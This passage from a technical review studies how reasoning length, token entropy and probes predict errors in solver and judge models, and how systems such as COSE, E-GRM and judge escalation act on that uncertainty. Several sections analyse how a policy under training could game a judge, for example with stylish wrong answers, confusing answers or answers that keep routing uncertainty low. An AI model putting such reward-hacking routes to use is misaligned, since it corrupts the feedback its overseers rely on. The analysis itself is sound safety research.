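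Multiple choice also lowers the best possible score, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model has accuracy a, would be right by chance with probability c, and either knows an answer or guesses at random. The fraction of questions it knows is then

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

and no signal computed from its output can be expected to exceed an AUROC of

K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

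The first term is the share of the model's right answers that come from knowledge, which a perfect signal would rank above every wrong answer. The rest are lucky guesses, which no signal can separate from wrong answers better than chance. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the four-option questions in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, so its ceiling is 0.735. A judge that either approves or rejects has two options, so if it is right 80% of the time, its ceiling is 0.875.

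Guessing explains only part of the gap, though. OpenThinker2 got 84% of MedQA's four-option medical exam questions right. At that accuracy, guessing alone would limit the score for reasoning length to 0.97, but length scored only 0.78.

Answer format cannot be the whole explanation either. Two of the datasets Devic and colleagues used, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for free-form answers, yet length averaged 0.66 and 0.57 on them for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, compared with 0.79 and 0.71 for the reasoning models. Length seems to predict errors better when the amount of written work a model does varies. Almost all models vary in this way on mathematics problems, but on trivia questions it is mainly reasoning models that do. On TriviaQA, the ordinary model wrote an average of 755 characters when it was right and 886 when it was wrong, while Skywork-OR1 wrote 2,666 and 4,601. This account fits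 both sets of results, although neither study tests it directly.

Low accuracy alone does not stop reasoning length from predicting errors, which matters for interpreting the weak results on hard datasets. Devic and colleagues warn that length may work poorly where a model is rarely right, but on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Gemma-3-12B solved only 20% of the problems and length still scored at least 0.757.

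### Moving the signal to another domain

In all eight models Althoubi tested, length predicted errors less well outside MATH-500, with an AUROC 0.079 to 0.220 lower on four other benchmarks combined. This drop was larger than for any other signal he compared in six of the models, and practically tied for the largest in the other two. The log-probability of the output predicted errors better outside MATH-500 in six of the eight models.

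A token count has no parameters that could overfit, so the loss must come from the new collection of outputs. Two of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, which lowers the score for the reasons above. Pooling the benchmarks is a further problem because their typical lengths differ. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged 16,058 tokens on an AIME problem and 4,896 on a question from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam. A correct AIME solution will often be longer than a wrong MMLU-Pro answer, so ranking them together makes length look like a worse predictor of errors. Comparing lengths only within one kind of task, as ResponseRank does with response times, might remove part of the loss.

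Calibration worsens more than ranking when a confidence score is applied to a different model family. Althoubi fitted a score from six signals, including length, on one family of models and applied it to another. A score fitted on Gemma-3 still ranked Olmo-3's answers with an AUROC of 0.837, but its calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo-3 itself. A system that multiplies rewards by such a score would need new gold labels when the judge changes, even if the old score still put the answers in roughly the right order.

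### Hesitation words and average entropy

Devic and colleagues counted how often each trace used any of the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy, which they call forking tokens. In OpenThinker2, this count predicted errors slightly better than length did (0.738 against 0.728). Counting a single word scored 0.724, and in seven of the ten datasets that word was "maybe". The 0.724 overstates how well this method works, because the researchers chose the word for each dataset after seeing which one best predicted errors.

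The number of forking tokens correlates strongly with reasoning length, with a median rank correlation above 0.8. Althoubi found that counting hesitation words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807. When he controlled for length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. On this evidence, these words predict errors mostly because longer traces contain more of every common word.

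Averaging the entropy over all tokens avoids this problem. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested this average on three recent reasoning models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1), with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They left out answers cut off by the token limit, which would have been long and wrong. Length scored 0.686 and average entropy 0.673.

They then sorted the outputs into ten bins by length, computed the AUROC within each bin and averaged the results. The AUROC for length fell to 0.524, because outputs in the same bin are about equally long. The AUROC for average entropy fell by only 0.015, so average entropy contains information about errors that length does not. For the entropy of the single most uncertain token, it fell by 0.050, perhaps because a longer trace has more chances to include an extreme value.

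Neither average entropy nor reasoning length was the better predictor of errors for every model. Before the control for length, average entropy scored higher than length in Qwen3.5 (0.728 against 0.677) and lower in Magistral 1.1 (0.608 against 0.678). Braun and colleagues got a better overall result, 0.711, by multiplying average entropy by a measure of doubt read from the model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning. This method requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models rarely give.

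### Adding length without adding thought

To test how length itself affects the measures, rather than only comparing outputs of similar length, Braun and colleagues artificially lengthened reasoning traces. They had Gemma 4 answer 24 easy questions, such as the color of snow, without reasoning. They then kept each answer but inserted a count (1, 2, 3 and so on) of up to 20,000 tokens where the reasoning would go. At every length they checked that the answer was still the model's preferred one, so correctness stayed constant as length increased.

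Measures that add up values over the trace rose, because every extra token contributes something. Measures that average over the trace, including average entropy, fell toward the value of the filler, because the next number in a count is easy to predict. A small example shows the size of the effect. Take a trace of 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, and add 900 filler tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each:

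| Measure | Before | After | Apparent change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 100 | 1,000 | much lower |
| Average entropy | 0.5 | 0.059 | much higher |
| Summed entropy | 50 | 59 | slightly lower |

Summed entropy is least affected by predictable filler, although 20,000 tokens of filler would still outweigh the original 50. It also predicts errors reasonably well on ordinary traces. In Devic and colleagues' plots for OpenThinker2, it beat trace length on all four datasets, by 0.008 to 0.032.

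The test used one model, and no reasoning model would count to 20,000 on its own in answer to such a question. The test shows how the formulas behave, not how often real traces contain filler. Real traces do contain a lot of repetition, however. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. About 87% of the traces proposed only one answer, but the models proposed it between five and nine times on average before they stopped. Much of a trace's length can therefore come after the model has found its answer, and that part reflects how readily the model stops checking.

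### Steering a model's confidence

Cheng and colleagues then changed a model's confidence and measured how its reasoning length changed. Each time the model proposed an answer, they added a prompt asking for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They averaged the model's internal activations separately over high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then subtracted the low average from the high one to get a direction in activation space. Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes raises its stated confidence, and subtracting it lowers that confidence.

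Adding the direction after an answer proposal in the middle of a trace shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average, and subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511. Accuracy changed little in either case. Adding a small amount from the start shortened traces by 8.4% to 20.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points on average. The losses were larger on some hard problems. Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%, probably because the model no longer went back to fix early steps. Starting the steering only after 5,000 tokens restored most of the lost accuracy, but traces were then only 3.0% to 10.4% shorter.

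In the experiment by Kiani and colleagues, extra time made people less confident without measurably changing their accuracy. Here, confidence instead affects the time spent, again with little change in accuracy. A short trace can therefore reflect confidence that is unrelated to whether the model's answer is correct.

Text can have a similar effect. At points where a model was about to reconsider, Cheng and colleagues inserted a sentence into its reasoning that confidently restated the proposed answer. All three models became more likely to end their reasoning within the next 128 tokens, and the increase was larger than with steering. A neutral sentence produced between two fifths and two thirds of that increase, so repetition explains part of it. The experiment did not test whether a similar sentence in the material under review would shorten a judge's reasoning.

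Without steering, a model's stated confidence in a proposal correlated only weakly with whether it then stopped (0.15 across all traces). In some traces, the model settled for an answer because it had already spent so long. Cheng and colleagues caution that steering shows what effects the direction can have, but not that models rely on it as much without steering.

### Certainty at the end of the reasoning

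After a model has reasoned in writing, the entropy of the tokens that state its answer is a poor measure of its doubt, even though it can seem more direct than reasoning length. The model has usually already named its answer in the reasoning, so stating it at the end is close to copying.

Althoubi measured the average entropy of the answer tokens in all eight models. In the larger Olmo-3 model, this entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME. Trusting low-entropy answers on MATH-500 would therefore have favored errors. Over all five benchmarks, the eight models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.453 to 0.621.

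He also cites *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), in which Utkarsh Bahuguna had small models answer science questions repeatedly. When a model's answer differed from its usual one, the median log-probability margin was still 20.52, or odds of about 800 million to one. Model certainty was just as high for these answers as for those that agreed with the majority. Other work that Althoubi cites found that writing out reasoning raises a model's confidence more when its answer is wrong than when it is right, and that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply.

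His own attempt to show this at the answer token is less conclusive. He combined six signals in a linear score, in which the weight on the answer's log-probability for Qwen3-8B was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. He takes this to mean that, with reasoning on, a more confident answer token predicts an error. But each weight measures what a signal adds to the other five, so it can be negative even if a higher log-probability on its own predicts a correct answer. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes.

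Stated confidence has a related problem. Skywork-OR1 gave its confidence only in multiples of 5, mostly above 60 and especially often 85 or 95. Soft scores could lose information in the same way if a judge's reasoning settles the verdict before the judge writes it.

Sampling several answers and measuring how much they differ predicts errors better. Althoubi computed the entropy of the eight final answers to each problem, and its average AUROC was between 0.828 and 0.879 for every model. This measure differs from token entropy and needs eight traces per problem, while the other measures need one. Reasoning weakens this measure too, because it makes wrong answers more alike. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from Qwen3-32B to the same problem matched with probability 0.297 with reasoning off and 0.487 with it on.

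A signal with a good AUROC may also change few decisions. Althoubi used confidence signals, including length, to weight the votes among the eight answers, and compared this with a simple majority vote. In 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, weighting never produced a statistically significant improvement. The weighted and unweighted votes performed the same in 98.5% of cases. Discounting a reward differs from weighting votes because it can have an effect without changing the verdict, but the result is still a reason not to judge a signal by its AUROC alone.

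The measures break down under different conditions:

| Measure | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | The amount of written work varies with the question, as in mathematics | More reasoning cannot settle the question, the ranking mixes different kinds of task, or something other than difficulty changes how long the model reasons |
| Count of hesitation words | Traces differ widely in length | Traces are about equally long |
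| Average token entropy | Outputs are about equally long, so that length cannot separate them | Predictable text dilutes the average; its accuracy also varies between models |
| Entropy at the answer tokens | No dependable condition; it helped one model on AIME and misled on MATH-500 | Written reasoning has already fixed the answer |

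## Systems that act on a judge's uncertainty

The solver results matter for training only if the same signals predict errors when a model grades someone else's answer. The signals could be weaker in judging, because a judge often chooses between only two verdicts and so is frequently right by luck, and because the length of its reasoning may depend on how much text it has to check. There is less evidence on judges than on solvers, and most systems that act on a judge's uncertainty use a signal other than its effort to decide how much effort to spend.

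### Effort and errors in judges

Timing gives some evidence that judges work longer on difficult cases. Xu and colleagues made eight comparisons of how long DeepSeek-R1 took on uncertain pairs and on random ones, four on RM-Bench and four on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The uncertain pairs took longer in all eight, by 3% to 70% after subtracting the time the reward model needed by itself. The largest gap was for the 719 uncertain pairs from RewardBench.

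But the comparison used seconds rather than tokens, and the service accepted only 200 requests per minute. At that rate, 719 requests take at least 216 seconds however easy they are, which can hide a difference in deliberation. A few very slow replies can also exaggerate a difference, because the requests ran in parallel and the run ended only with the last reply. The comparison also does not show whether DeepSeek-R1 made more mistakes on the pairs that took it longer.

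Accuracy and computation appear side by side in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, where Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran small Qwen3 judges on RewardBench with reasoning switched on and off. These are the results with reasoning on for their smallest and largest judges, with computation as a multiple of what the same judge used without reasoning:

| Category | 0.6B judge: computation | 0.6B judge: accuracy | 4B judge: computation | 4B judge: accuracy |
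|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.41 | 83.0% | 1.47 | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 1.71 | 46.6% | 1.87 | 78.8% |
| Safety | 1.42 | 48.1% | 1.50 | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 4.28 | 70.3% | 2.45 | 96.1% |

Both judges used more computation on hard chat than on ordinary chat and were less accurate there, as an effort signal requires. This pattern does not hold across the other categories. The larger judge used the most computation on reasoning, where it was as accurate as on ordinary chat. The smaller one used almost the same computation on chat and safety, but was right 83% of the time on one and 48% on the other. These are category averages, and the multiples also depend on prompt length, so they are weak evidence about individual verdicts. They are consistent with the finding from solvers that comparing effort across different kinds of task is unreliable.

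### Token entropy, stated confidence and probes

The most direct test would be to measure, using AUROC, how well the length of a judge's trace separates its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. Radharapu and colleagues compared eleven other confidence estimates, including token entropy but not trace length, on JudgeBench, a set of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. They focused on a linear probe, a small model that predicts whether a verdict is right from the judge's activations at its last token. They trained it on verdicts with gold labels by minimizing the average of (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the predicted probability that the verdict is right and y is 1 if it was right and 0 if not. They also asked each judge to express its uncertainty in words before the verdict so the probe could use that too.

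The AUROCs for three of the estimates are below. The J1 judges are the same base models after J1's developers fine-tuned them for judging.

| Judge | Token entropy | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.509 | 0.535 | 0.554 |
| Llama 70B | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.596 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.508 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
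| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.643 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.468 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

Token entropy averages 0.53, close to guessing, whereas average entropy scored 0.673 for the solvers that Braun and colleagues tested. Lucky guesses may explain some of the shortfall, since they lower the ceiling to 0.67 for a judge that is right on 60% of pairs, but they affect every column equally. For Qwen 32B, entropy was almost useless on a benchmark where stated confidence and the probe scored about 0.7, so the judge's output and activations contained information that entropy did not capture.

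In all three pairs of models, entropy was a better predictor in the J1 version than in the base model. Three pairs is a small sample, but the result resembles Devic and colleagues' finding that reasoning training strengthened the length signal in solvers.

The probe improved calibration more than ranking. In the six Llama and Qwen judges, its calibration error was 37% to 58% lower than that of stated confidence on JudgeBench, but higher on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues, who trained the probe on neither benchmark, attribute this to its conservative estimates, which suit difficult data but are underconfident on an easy benchmark where judges are usually right.

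The probe does not measure effort, but its input depends on the text the judge reads, so a policy's output could in principle shift the probe's reading. Radharapu and colleagues propose giving uncertain verdicts less weight in training, but they tested the probe only on fixed answers.

### COSE: weighting updates by token entropy

Wei and colleagues did put a judge's token entropy into a training loop, in a system called COSE. One language model plays four roles. As Proposer it writes questions, as Validator it rates their quality, as Solver it answers them, and as Judge it grades the answers. Training uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), which, like GRPO, makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. COSE multiplies each of the Solver's updates by a weight:

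w = v · c_V · c_J, limited to the range from 0.1 to 1

Here v is the Validator's rating of the question, rescaled to between 0 and 1, c_V is the Validator's confidence in that rating, and c_J is the Judge's confidence in its grade. Each confidence is the average of 1 − H / log |V| over all output tokens, including the reasoning. Updates to the Proposer use only v · c_V.

Confidence also affects which questions the Solver sees again. COSE draws each question with a probability proportional to

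v · c_V · max(4p(1 − p), 0.1)

where p is the average grade of the Solver's answers to it. The factor 4p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so training concentrates on questions that the Solver gets right about half the time.

COSE therefore acts on deliberation effort, measured as token entropy, but the formula compresses confidence into a narrow range. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, about the size of Qwen's, log |V| is 11.93. A judge with an average entropy of 0.3 has a confidence of 1 − 0.3/11.93 = 0.975, and one with twice that entropy has a confidence of 0.950. Doubling the judge's entropy thus reduces the weight by less than 3%, while lowering the Validator's rating from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces it by 44%.

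Wei and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two answers. A correct answer about a train's speed gets a Judge confidence of 0.94 and a weight of 0.67, while a wrong answer about filling a leaking tank gets 0.31 and the minimum weight of 0.1. Under their formula, a confidence of 0.31 requires an average entropy of about 8, as if the judge were choosing among several thousand equally likely tokens at every position. They attribute the low confidence to an entropy spike at the final-answer token, but in a 100-token output, one token can lower the confidence by at most 0.01.

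If both confidences were instead 0.975 for the correct train answer and 0.95 for the wrong tank answer, the wrong answer's update would have 62% of the weight of the correct one's, compared with 15% in the illustration. Most of the remaining difference would come from the Validator's ratings of the questions, 0.78 for the train question and 0.51 for the tank question.

The Solver can influence c_J because the Judge reads its answer. An answer that leads the Judge to write predictable text, such as long quotations, would lower the average entropy. The Solver would gain little from this because the range is narrow, and it would gain far more from a higher grade. Training the Solver also changes the Judge, because all four roles share the same weights even though only the Proposer's and Solver's outputs produce updates. If training makes the model write more predictably in general, the Judge's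 confidence could rise without its grades becoming more accurate.

### The size of COSE's gains

Wei and colleagues trained four small models for 100 to 260 steps and tested them on 19 benchmarks. These are the average scores before and after training:

| Model | General reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.6 → 86.5 | 53.6 → 79.6 | 44.1 → 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6 → 62.5 | 49.5 → 54.6 | 69.5 → 70.6 |
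| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.3 → 86.3 | 48.0 → 81.4 | 54.0 → 54.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.1 → 86.8 | 74.8 → 83.3 | 74.8 → 75.1 |

The language model gpt-4.1-nano graded the answers in the first two columns, using a reference answer when there was one. The researchers graded code by running tests. The largest gains therefore appear only where a language model did the grading. Wei and colleagues expected a smaller effect on code because reliable feedback leaves less for confidence weighting to correct. This argument is weaker than it seems because the system's training feedback comes from its own Judge.

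Some of the scores are hard to believe. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 44% to 95% on MMLU and from 30% to 82.7% on GPQA. Gemma-3-12B, which has twenty times as many parameters, answered only 38.6% of GPQA's Diamond subset correctly in Althoubi's tests. Even before training, Qwen3-4B scored 85% on GPQA. These figures suggest that gpt-4.1-nano accepted many wrong answers, or that something else went wrong in the evaluation. Scoring most of GPQA and MMLU by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one would show whether the scores are right.

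Confidence weighting cannot explain most of the increase in general reasoning. MAE, an earlier system that trains on a judge's verdicts without such weights, scored 83.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, close to COSE's 86.3. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights from COSE, Qwen3-0.6B still scored 80.7 in general reasoning. Its mathematics score fell further, from 79.6 to 69.3, and on Llama-3.2-3B, MAE scored 58.7 in mathematics, far below COSE's 81.4. But removing the weight w seems to remove the Validator's rating v as well as the two confidences, so the test does not isolate the effect of entropy.

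Replacing normalized entropy with any of four other confidence formulas changed the general reasoning average by at most 0.6 points. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that COSE is insensitive to the choice of formula, but one would also expect a small change if confidence had little influence on training.

Wei and colleagues do not report how often the Judge was wrong during training, so it is unknown whether COSE reduced the influence of false acceptances. On Llama-3.2-3B, several mathematics scores rose for 40 to 60 steps and then partly fell. They attribute this decline to flawed solutions that the Judge confidently approved, and conclude that weighting slows the damage but does not prevent it. Checking the Judge's verdicts against gold labels would have tested that explanation. The TriviaQA results for Qwen3-4B also conflict. The main results show a rise from 66.0 to 73.3, while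 the discussion of the training curves describes a drop of 11 points.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Instead of shrinking an uncertain update, a system can pay for a better verdict. Xu and colleagues use a fast reward model for most comparisons and send the rest to DeepSeek-R1. Their reward model reads a prompt with two answers and estimates the difference in reward between them. It also computes an uncertainty

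u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

where φ is a list of numbers representing the pair, Σ is a matrix computed from the training pairs and λ is a scaling constant. The product φᵀΣφ is small when the training data included many similar pairs and large when the pair is unfamiliar. If u exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides.

Xu and colleagues designed u to capture doubt that arises because the reward model has seen too few comparable examples. A judge that generalizes better can help in those cases. This choice of u separates them from cases where people disagree about which answer is better and a stronger judge adds little.

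Routing by u was more accurate than sending the same number of pairs at random:

| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
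| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, routing achieved 86% of the improvement possible with DeepSeek-R1 while making 42.5% of the calls. On RM-Bench, it achieved 69% with 44.1% of the calls. The reward model made many mistakes on RM-Bench, some with low uncertainty.

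Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 19,000 prompts. The policy generated four answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage was its average reward difference from the other three. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts counted as a difference of +2, 0 or −2. For example, if the reward model estimates that answer A beats the others by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, A's advantage is 0.3. If the last comparison goes to DeepSeek-R1 instead and it picks the other answer, A's advantage becomes (0.5 + 0.3 − 2)/3 = −0.4, so training discourages A instead of reinforcing it.

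Routing had a small effect on the trained policies. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers with those of an older GPT-4, the win rate was 28.1% without routing, 29.8% when 18.3% of comparisons were routed to DeepSeek-R1 based on uncertainty, and 28.5% when a similar number were routed at random. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so these differences could be noise. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a similar test, the length-adjusted win rates were 25.4% without routing, 26.5% with uncertainty-based routing, and 26.0% with random routing.

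The reward model does the same amount of work on every pair, so its uncertainty u doesn't measure effort. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could provide an effort signal, but the system discards that reasoning and treats every verdict as equally reliable. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's own uncertainty in future work. The policy can influence u by writing answers that resemble the reward model's training data, because the reward model then scores the pair itself instead of passing it to DeepSeek-R1. The policy would benefit whenever the reward model overrates such answers and DeepSeek-R1 would not.

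### Reasoning only when quick answers disagree

E-GRM, which Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reason Only When Needed*, uses one model for both the quick and the careful judgment. It first produces five short answers in parallel with different sampling settings. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several full chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

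In E-GRM, agreement among samples determines how much the judge deliberates, so an effort signal computed from the traces would mostly reflect whether the quick answers agreed. On the MATH dataset, 58% of problems needed no written reasoning. Xue and colleagues report in their text that this reduced latency by 62% and computation by 49%, but their ablation shows smaller savings. Latency fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds (35%) and computation from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations (33%). Accuracy was higher with selective reasoning than with reasoning on every problem (78.4% against 75.2%), which they attribute to errors that unnecessary reasoning introduces on easy problems.

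These savings come from solving mathematics problems, not from grading answers. Agreement is also weaker evidence when only two verdicts are possible. Five wrong solutions to a mathematics problem will often differ, but a judge that guesses at random between "correct" and "incorrect" five times will give the same verdict at least four times in 37.5% of cases, and half of those verdicts will be wrong.

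A persuasive wrong answer causes a larger problem. If each of the five quick verdicts independently has a 90% chance of approving it, at least four will approve it 92% of the time, and in those cases the judge skips reasoning. A policy could therefore influence the signal by producing answers that make a consistent first impression. Xue and colleagues trained their judge with reinforcement learning, but that training does not show what happens when another model is trained against the agreement rule.

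### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measure how a policy's writing can affect a judge's confidence. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. Li and colleagues take the largest probability as its confidence, q. They accept the verdict if q reaches a threshold and otherwise ask OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model that cost about 277 times as much per judgment.

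JEV's confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.73 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on HaluEval, which tests whether answers agree with supplied evidence. JEV writes no reasoning before its verdict, so its confidence is closer to the entropy of the answer tokens than to a measure of deliberation effort. Its probabilities may remain informative because no earlier reasoning has settled the verdict.

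The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 on a small labeled sample and then applied it to 1,610 new pairs, showing JEV each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities:

| Pairs | JEV alone | Combined system | GPT-6 Astra alone | Share escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 67% |
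| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41% |

The escalated pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. The combined system could outperform GPT-6 Astra on RewardBench because the two judges made different mistakes. The procedure worked less well with some other inexpensive judges. On JudgeBench, the combined system scored 7.4 points below GPT-6 Astra when GPT-OSS 120B replaced JEV, and 4.4 points below when Gemini 3 Flash did.

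Thresholds also have to suit the task. Li and colleagues recommend labeling about 100 local examples and giving each a value d: 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. They then choose the threshold that escalates least while satisfying

mean(d) − 1.645 · s / √n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d and n the number of examples. This requires even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two percentage points. On one new dataset, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points in the sample, but the pessimistic estimate was 4.3, so the rule raised the threshold to 0.95. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, the combined system matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2%. It had to escalate 74% of the pairs, however, and saved only a quarter of the cost.

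Li and colleagues used RM-Bench to test the effect of writing style, because it presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate versions. When both answers had the same style, JEV's confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.839. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, the AUROC fell to 0.764 and JEV's accuracy on single judgments fell from 85.4% to 76.6%. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell much less, from 91.8% to 90.1%. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept all of JEV's verdicts with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95. Of these, 5% were wrong when the styles matched and 17% were wrong when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

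An output's style can therefore make a judge's confidence less reliable even when the content stays the same. The benchmark's designers wrote these versions, and no policy had trained to exploit JEV, so the result shows a weakness that a policy might find during training. With a threshold of 0.99, the combined system would have matched GPT-6 Astra on these pairs, but it would have had to escalate 76% of them.

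JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its correct judgments from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.498) on 200 general responses that it had to check for false statements without any reference text. It agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of them, with an average confidence of 0.91. Escalating to a stronger model would not have helped much, as GPT-5.4 agreed on 56.0% with an average confidence of 0.96. Training depends most on model judges for this kind of task, open-ended writing with no reference answer.

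## What each design rewards: a mathematical account

A judge's uncertainty can enter training as a penalty, a discount, a weight on the update or a trigger for a stronger judge. Each use creates a different incentive for the policy to change how long the judge deliberates. Let s be the judge's score of an output, between 0 and 1, L the length of the judge's trace, and R the policy's reward. Let u be an uncertainty that rises with L, and c a confidence between 0 and 1 that falls with L.

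### Penalties, defaults and weights

The simplest design subtracts a penalty:

R = s − ku, with k > 0

The reward falls by k for every unit of uncertainty, whatever the score, so every output gains from a quicker verdict, even a rejected one. If the judge rejects a whole GRPO group with s = 0, the rewards differ only in u, and training reinforces the answer that the judge rejected fastest. That is probably the most obviously wrong answer, so the penalty tends to give near misses lower rewards than clear failures.

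A designer can instead shrink the score toward a default b when confidence is low:

R = cs + (1 − c)b

The derivative of R with respect to c is s − b, so a quicker verdict raises the reward for outputs that score above the default b and lowers it for those that score below. Setting b to zero gives the plain discount cs, under which a quicker verdict raises the reward for every output with a positive score.

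With a higher default, a policy that can't write an acceptable answer earns more by writing a confusing one. For illustration, if c = exp(−L/1000), confidence is 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.22 after 1,500. With b = 0.5, an answer that the judge rejects outright (s = 0) earns 0.09 if the judge took 200 tokens to reject it and 0.39 if it took 1,500.

Weighting the update, as COSE does, has the same split. If A is the advantage computed from scores alone, the weighted update is proportional to cA, whose derivative with respect to c is A. A quick verdict strengthens the reinforcement of an above-average output, and a slow verdict softens the punishment of a below-average one. In GRPO the two designs are nearly the same, because

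cA = c(s − mean) / standard deviation

and c(s − mean) is how far the shrunken reward lies from the default when b is the group's mean score. The remaining difference is that GRPO would center and rescale the shrunken rewards again, while it leaves the weighted advantages as they are.

COSE also limits the pressure by leaving confidence out of the reward and keeping the weight between 0.1 and 1, so a change in confidence can multiply an update by at most ten. Wei and colleagues set the floor above zero to preserve exploration, but as a result a confusing wrong answer also receives at least a tenth of its full penalty.

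### Thresholds and soft scores

Routing replaces the gradual discount with a jump. Let g be the cheap grader's score, J the stronger judge's score and τ the threshold:

R = g if u ≤ τ, and R = J if u > τ

If an output's uncertainty stays below the threshold with probability q, its expected reward is qg + (1 − q)J. This rises with q when g, the low-compute grader's score, is larger than J, and falls when g is smaller. A policy therefore gains by keeping uncertainty low on outputs that this grader overrates and raising it on outputs that it underrates.

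The results of Xu and colleagues on RM-Bench suggest that the fast grader overrates stylish wrong answers. Their reward model picked the better answer in 87.2% of pairs when style favored it, but in only 44.9% when style favored the worse one. Routing 44.1% of all pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised these figures to 93.6% and 65.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 94.0% and 78.9%. Routing achieved nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's improvement where style and quality agreed, but only 60% of it where they conflicted. Many of the pairs in which the reward model preferred a stylish wrong answer must have fallen below the threshold for routing.

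Xu and colleagues' system also creates the opposite incentive. It converts a win according to DeepSeek-R1 into a large reward difference, so an answer that the reward model only slightly prefers gets a higher reward if the comparison goes to DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1 agrees. Escalation therefore benefits good answers that the reward model underrates.

A soft score contains no explicit confidence term, but it rewards certainty at the top of the scale. In the middle, spread alone doesn't lower the reward. A judge that puts half its probability on 4 and half on 6 gives the same reward as one that is sure of 5. Near the top, a high average limits the spread. For marks between 0 and M with average m, the variance can't exceed m(M − m). On a scale from 0 to 9, an average of 4.5 allows a standard deviation of up to 4.5, while an average of 8.9 allows at most 0.94. A policy that raises its soft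 score to 9 must have made the judge certain of its verdict, even if the verdict is wrong. At the bottom of the scale, doubt increases the reward, because any probability on a higher mark raises the average above 0.

A soft score reflects how certain the evaluator is about the final mark. The evaluator can reach that certainty after a trace of any length, so a soft score alone doesn't reward a short trace.

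### Four outputs under a discount

Suppose a policy writes four answers to one question and the judge scores them as follows. The confidence is again exp(−L/1000).

| Output | Score s | Trace length L | Confidence c | Advantage from s | Product cs | Advantage from cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and intricate | 0.90 | 1,200 | 0.301 | +0.65 | 0.271 | −0.59 |
| Correct and plain | 0.90 | 400 | 0.670 | +0.65 | 0.603 | +0.77 |
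| Wrong and fluent | 0.85 | 200 | 0.819 | +0.42 | 0.696 | +1.14 |
| Wrong and intricate | 0.40 | 1,500 | 0.223 | −1.72 | 0.089 | −1.33 |

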